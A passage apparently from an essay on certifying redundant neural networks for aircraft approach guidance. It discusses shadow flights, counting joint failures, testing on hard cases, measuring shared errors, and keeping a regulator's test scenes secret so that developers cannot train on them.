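Shadow operation, in which both networks run in flight without controlling anything, would let engineers count joint failures instead of relying on judgement. For a failure classed as major, 300,000 hours without a joint failure would be enough in principle, and 100 aircraft could fly that in a year. This method suits the level C functions that EASA's current guidance allows.

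Joint failures are difficult to find. The recorder can flag an event when the networks disagree, but nothing looks wrong when they make the same mistake. The manufacturer therefore needs a separate source of the right answer for every approach. Satellite navigation and a survey of the airport can supply it for runways. Transponder signals could supply it for other aircraft, but they would leave out gliders and balloons that carry no transponder, and these may be the objects that both networks miss.

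The count also applies only to the two networks that flew. Littlewood and Strigini point out that repairing a program can introduce a new fault, and that only a long run without failure restores confidence. Retraining changes weights throughout a network, so a manufacturer that retrained one network after a joint failure could count little of the earlier flight time as evidence. A small operator would wait much longer for the evidence, since a fleet of ten aircraft would need ten years to collect it.

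A manufacturer needs far fewer tests if it concentrates on hard cases. Suppose joint failures occur only in the hardest 1% of approaches, such as those in fog or into a low sun. To show that the overall joint failure rate is below one in a million, the manufacturer has to show a rate below one in 10,000 on the hard approaches. That takes 30,000 separate hard approaches instead of three million ordinary ones.

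A much smaller test can measure how many failures the networks share. If each network fails on 5% of 2,000 hard scenes, or about 100, independent networks would have about five failures in common. If the test instead found 40 in common, the share would be 40%, plus or minus ten percentage points. The regulator could use this measured share in place of an assumed one. Nagao and Machida show that no voting rule can remove an error that every detector makes. A regulator could therefore set a pass mark for shared errors before the manufacturer designs the monitor.

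The saving depends on the assumption that joint failures occur only in the listed conditions. Without that assumption, the manufacturer still has to test the other 99% of approaches, which brings the total back to nearly three million trials. The regulator would also need to know how often each hard condition occurs in service, which shadow flights could record.

Developers who know the hard cases will train on them. That improves the networks but spoils the test, because good results on familiar scenes are weak evidence of how the networks will handle the next unusual one. Sion and April propose that the builder of a coding agent should receive individual examples of failure but never see the tests. A regulator could similarly keep its collection of hard scenes secret and replace any scene it disclosed. It would have to pay for a steady supply of rare conditions, and the collection could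 include only those that somebody had thought to look for.
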